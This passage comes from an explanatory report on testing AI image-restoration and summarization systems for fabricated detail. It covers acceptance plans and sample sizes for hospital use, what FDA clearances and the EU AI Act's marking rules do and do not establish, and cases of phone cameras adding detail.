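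In the invented consultation, the evaluator could change "two weeks" in passage 7 to "17 days". The new interval has to replace the old one everywhere in the source, or the summary could reasonably use either. A faithful summary would give the interval as 17 days. If it still gives two weeks, the model's prior has overridden the source. If it leaves the interval out, the evaluator should count that separately as an omission.

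The evaluator also needs ordinary versions, such as "three weeks", to separate the prior's effect from misreading, as in the test with wrong totals on cost sheets. A model can give different answers to the same input, so each version needs several runs.

Deleting a fact from the source before summarizing it can test for invented details. Without passage 5, the record has no information about allergies, so "no known allergies" in the summary would be a fabricated reassurance. A doctor could read it as proof that somebody asked the patient.

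A summarization system can read a changed sentence in its source, so if the summary ignores the change, the cause is the system rather than missing data. In image restoration, by contrast, a cyst added in the null space does not appear in the data the system receives.

Other tests plant false facts to see whether models reject them. A software vendor's article, Respan (2026), describes experiments at Mount Sinai in which researchers put one invented detail, such as a fake laboratory result, into each of 300 patient descriptions. The researchers counted it as hallucination when a model repeated or elaborated on the detail, which the six models tested did in 65.9% of cases. In a summary, repeating the detail would be correct, because the source contains it. A model trained to resist false details might therefore do well in those experiments but silently "correct" an unusual dose in a summary.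 The safest summary reports the dose as written and flags it for someone to check.

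## Deciding on release, labels and records

An error rate that is harmless for one use of a restoration system may be intolerable for another. A hospital, police force or archive deciding whether to use a system should therefore write down what it will accept before it sees any test results. Otherwise it may adjust the standard to fit them.

### Writing an acceptance plan

Suppose a hospital wants to use denoising software on fast brain MRI scans. It could proceed like this:

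1. List the details that doctors will act on, such as a small lesion or the tissue around an implant.
2. Run the pasting test on each detail. If the scan can't settle whether a detail is present, exclude that use, because no test score will make the software reliable for it.
3. Set the highest tolerable rate for each error.
4. Choose test patients, including enough with each rare condition, and take a conventional scan of each one as a reference.
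5. Fix the software version, the settings and the definition of an error, and choose the readers who will count errors.
6. State how many errors will stop the release.

The tolerable error rate depends on how likely later checks are to catch the error. A false lesion usually prompts a second look. If radiologists check every new finding on a conventional sequence and catch 90% of the false ones, a 1% error rate in the software falls to 0.1% after the check. An erased lesion gives nobody a reason to look again, so the hospital needs to test for erased lesions more strictly.

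The rates in this example plan are illustrative. The patient numbers are the minimum needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below the limit.

| Error | Highest tolerable rate | Test patients | Errors that stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
| False lesion | 1% of patients without a lesion | 473 | 2 |
| Erased lesion | 5% of patients with a lesion | 59 | 1 |
| False structure near metal | 10% of patients with implants | 29 | 1 |

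The hospital can also approve the software for only part of a use. If it fails only near metal, for example, patients with metal implants can have conventional scans.

### How many cases a test needs

If a system fabricates nothing in 299 independent test cases, its true fabrication rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But requiring zero fabrications will reject a lot of good software. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would still fail this test about 26% of the time. Allowing a few fabrications would reject fewer good systems, but the test would need more cases to establish the same limit with the same confidence.

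| Failures allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% |

The hospital has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans for 299 cases, finds one failure and then adds 174 cases to qualify for the second row. Software with a true failure rate of 1% now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

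Rare conditions need their own test patients. If a condition occurs in 1% of patients, 300 ordinary patients will include about three who have it, and there is a 5% chance that they will include none. Even if the software handles all three correctly, it could still fail for up to 63% of patients with the condition. As with calibration by subgroup, the hospital should find more of these patients in its records. It should report their results separately, because mixing them with the ordinary cases would distort the overall rate.

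### What FDA clearance covers

The regulator may not have already done this work for a hospital. In the United States, image-reconstruction software usually reaches the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists a substantial-equivalence decision for GE's AIR Recon DL in August 2026.

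In March, the FDA (2026) cleared a new version of SwiftMR, made by AIRS Medical, the company that won the fastMRI challenge. The new version had to match an earlier version of SwiftMR. The public summary gives two numerical criteria. At the first denoising level, the average signal-to-noise ratio had to rise by at least 40% in at least 90% of the data set. Sharpening had to narrow a measured feature by between 0.13% and 4.5%, depending on the setting. A small false vessel could leave both measurements almost unchanged. The summary mentions anatomical fidelity only once, without figures, in a statement that images already processed by a scanner's own deep-learning software caused no problems.

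Subtle Medical's evidence for a CT product comes closer to testing for false structure. According to Innolitics' *SubtleHD-CT (1.x)* (2026), which reproduces the FDA summary, radiologists compared original and enhanced images side by side in 270 cases. The software was supposed to introduce no artifact that could affect diagnosis "in any image". But the reported result is an average score of 2 or better on a three-point scale, which would be met even if half the images scored 3 and half scored 1. The company states that no image had a harmful artifact, but the average can't establish this.

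If none of the 270 cases contained a fabrication, the overall rate would probably be below 1.1%. However, the cases covered 12 types of examination. If they were split evenly, each type would have 22 or 23 cases, and the upper limit on its fabrication rate would be about 12%. One type may have had only one case, since its minimum, average and maximum radiation doses are identical.

Other clearances relied on fewer cases. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software* reports that the first deep-learning CT reconstruction product cleared by the FDA was evaluated with bench tests and a retrospective study of 60 cases. Innolitics lists 34 data sets for one AIR Recon DL clearance. If no fabrications were found, the limit would be 4.9% for the 60 cases and 8.4% for the 34 data sets. For Sonic DL, another GE product, Innolitics (2025) lists 120 cases from 54 people. The limit would then be 2.5%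 if the cases were independent and 5.4% if each person counted only once.

Some developers ask readers about false structure more directly. Innolitics reports that in the studies for Deep Recon, a CT reconstruction method, readers assessed "structure fidelity" as well as noise and diagnostic quality.

Kc and colleagues at the FDA reviewed three common kinds of performance test. They concluded that whole-image scores and bench measurements don't assess hallucination, and that tests of how well observers detect lesions either don't assess it or haven't been studied for that purpose. Their own method, sFRC, appeared in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* in September 2025. The entry lists CT and MRI developers as the intended users and describes the tool as applicable to products that may later go through 510(k) clearance. The public summaries for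 SwiftMR and SubtleHD-CT mention no sFRC results, although the companies may have given the FDA more evidence than the summaries contain.

Clearance therefore shows that a product met its stated criteria, which may not include a limit on fabrication. A hospital should also check whether the tests covered its own equipment. Subtle Medical measured SubtleHD-CT's performance on phantom images made with filtered back projection, a conventional reconstruction method, and warns that performance may be unknown on images from iterative or deep-learning reconstruction.

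### What to keep

The most important record is the original input. The SubtleHD-CT summary tells radiologists to use the enhanced image only alongside the original, and the software stores both. If a hospital discards the original to save space, nobody can later check a suspicious detail against it or reprocess the scan with better software.

The record should also include the software version and every setting. SwiftMR has nine denoising levels and six sharpness levels, for 54 combinations, and it usually runs in the background. SubtleHD-CT has no user interface and takes its settings from configuration files. Without the record, a radiologist looking at the result may have no way to find out what the software did.

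A product's name doesn't identify its software version. A company can agree on a plan with the FDA for future changes, then update its software without a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). This lets companies fix faults quickly, but a hospital's test results may no longer apply after an update. The hospital should ask for notice of each update and repeat at least the tests most likely to reveal new errors.

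For a diffusion model, the record also needs to include the random seed, because the same input can produce different outputs with different seeds. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show whether anyone has changed the stored original.

Forensic work needs the same records so that another analyst can repeat the process. The NIST guidance requires examiners to judge any match on the original image. It also refers them to ASTM E2825, a general guide to forensic image processing, and ASTM E3445-24, which covers processing images for face recognition searches. According to the guidance, there was no known research at the time of publication on how widely investigators use generative tools with face recognition.

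An unaltered file can still mislead. Amped Software's *Fifty Shades of Fake* distinguishes integrity, meaning the file hasn't changed since the camera made it, from authenticity, meaning it accurately represents what it is said to show. A checksum helps establish integrity, but it can't reveal detail that the camera's software invented.

### Marking doubtful regions

A label such as "enhanced with AI" applies to the whole image, but readers need to know which parts the recorded data don't determine. The software should outline those regions, leave them blank or put visible noise back into them. The evaluator can identify them with the pasting test or from error bounds that are too wide for the intended use. Radiologists may want to switch the marks off while they examine the anatomy, but exported copies should have the marks in the image because a separate map is easily lost.

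It is much less clear whether such marks lead to better decisions. Giannakopoulos and colleagues found that uncertainty maps closely matched actual errors, but a radiologist may still misinterpret a map.

The evidence from forensic work is anecdotal. Amped Software describes an analyst who received an AI-enhanced video from police colleagues. The colleagues had used the free version of an enhancement tool, which put its maker's logo on the picture, so the analyst noticed the processing immediately. In another case, a witness supplied AI-enhanced photographs. Experts obtained the originals and processed them with conventional methods, but the results looked worse, and the prosecutor doubted the experts' skill. These stories suggest that a visible mark can alert a specialist to AI processing and that a sharp image can persuade a non-specialist. They don't show how often either happens, and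 they come from a company that sells conventional forensic tools.

A hospital could test its own marks by having radiologists read the same scans twice, several weeks apart, once with the marks and once without. Half of the radiologists would see the marked versions first. The scans should include known fabrications and real lesions in doubtful regions. Suppose readers reject 12 more fabrications with the marks but also dismiss five more real lesions. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm from each error, so the study has to report both numbers.

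### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

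The duty doesn't apply when a system assists with standard editing, when it doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning, or when the law authorises its use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The last exception doesn't override rules about disclosing evidence or admitting it in court.

The guidelines give examples of what providers do and don't have to mark:

| Usually exempt | Requires a mark |
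|---|---|
| Noise reduction and sharpening for clarity | Removing or inserting objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| Reconstruction within medical devices | Substantial changes to a face |
| Transcripts of conversations | Summaries of text |

These categories are a poor guide to reliability. An accurate summary needs a mark, but a transcript normally doesn't, even though speech recognisers sometimes add sentences that nobody spoke. The guidelines exempt noise reduction only if it leaves the meaning and substance unchanged, which an evaluator has to establish. A mark also shows only that AI produced or changed the content, not which details are doubtful. The rules are meant to prevent deception about where content came from, so a hospital or court needs its own rules about accuracy.

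Organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to label deep fakes visibly. The definition covers content that resembles real people, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, which would cover many of those who shared "unmasked" faces after the Minneapolis shooting. Companies that supply the tools must still mark the output.

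The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems mostly don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as law enforcement. The amendment also postponed the duties for AI in medical devices.

### Does sharpening a face alter it?

The guidelines exempt sharpening but require a mark for "substantial facial modification". An AI tool that enlarges a blurred face may both sharpen it and substantially modify it.

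To illustrate the problem, Amped Software's chief executive, Martino Jerian, shrank a photograph of the actor Tommy Lee Jones and enlarged it again with AI. The result looked much like the original, but the distinctive shape of the eyes had clearly changed. Jerian says it depends whether this is a substantial alteration. A casual viewer would see the same man, but an examiner comparing faces could be badly misled.

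One argument for an exemption is that the user asked only for a clearer picture, and the guidelines also exempt filling in pixels "for enhanced clarity". Marking every sharpened photograph would also make the mark almost meaningless. The argument against is that people are identified by small facial features, so changing those can change the picture's meaning even if the layout stays the same. *EU AI Act Article 50 for E-commerce Product Images*, from a company that sells image tools, warns against relying on a tool's name, because upscaling can either preserve an image or add generated detail.

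The stronger argument is that the answer depends on the input. Lightly sharpening a clear portrait changes little, but when a face is only 16 pixels wide, the software supplies most of what makes it recognisable. A provider could test this by shrinking known faces to different sizes, restoring them and measuring how far their identity shifts. It could then mark every output restored from a face smaller than the size at which the shift becomes large. The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

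### Phone cameras

Phone cameras create the same problem for people who never chose to use restoration software. In March 2023, a Reddit user blurred a picture of the moon, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed it from across a dark room with a Samsung phone. The photograph showed crater detail that the blurred picture lacked. Samsung explained that when its camera recognises the moon, it combines several frames and then uses a deep-learning system to enhance the detail. Users can switch the feature off.

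The moon always shows nearly the same face to Earth, so the craters the camera adds to a photograph of the real moon are mostly accurate, even if the sensor didn't record them. The craters it added to the photograph of the screen were false, which showed that the camera's prior could override what was in front of it. The same kind of processing is riskier for subjects that vary. Amped Software also reports that Samsung phones have added teeth to pictures of infants.

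Google took a more open approach in August 2025 with the Pixel 10 Pro, which uses a generative model to add detail at very high zoom. The phone attaches Content Credentials, a signed record in the file that discloses the use of AI, and also keeps the version without generated detail. But the credentials don't show which details the model invented, and they don't carry over to a screenshot.

If a zoomed photograph counts as substantially altered under Article 50, credentials alone may not be enough. The European Commission accepts weaker, metadata-only marking in narrow cases, such as a car navigation system whose output can't leave the vehicle. Phone photographs may not qualify, because people take them largely to share.

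Amped Software considers phone video somewhat more trustworthy than still photographs for now, because a phone recording 30 frames a second has little time to process each one. But video frames are usually less detailed and more compressed than photographs. An investigator who receives a phone photograph should ask for the file from the phone itself, the phone's model and camera settings, and any unprocessed version the phone has kept.
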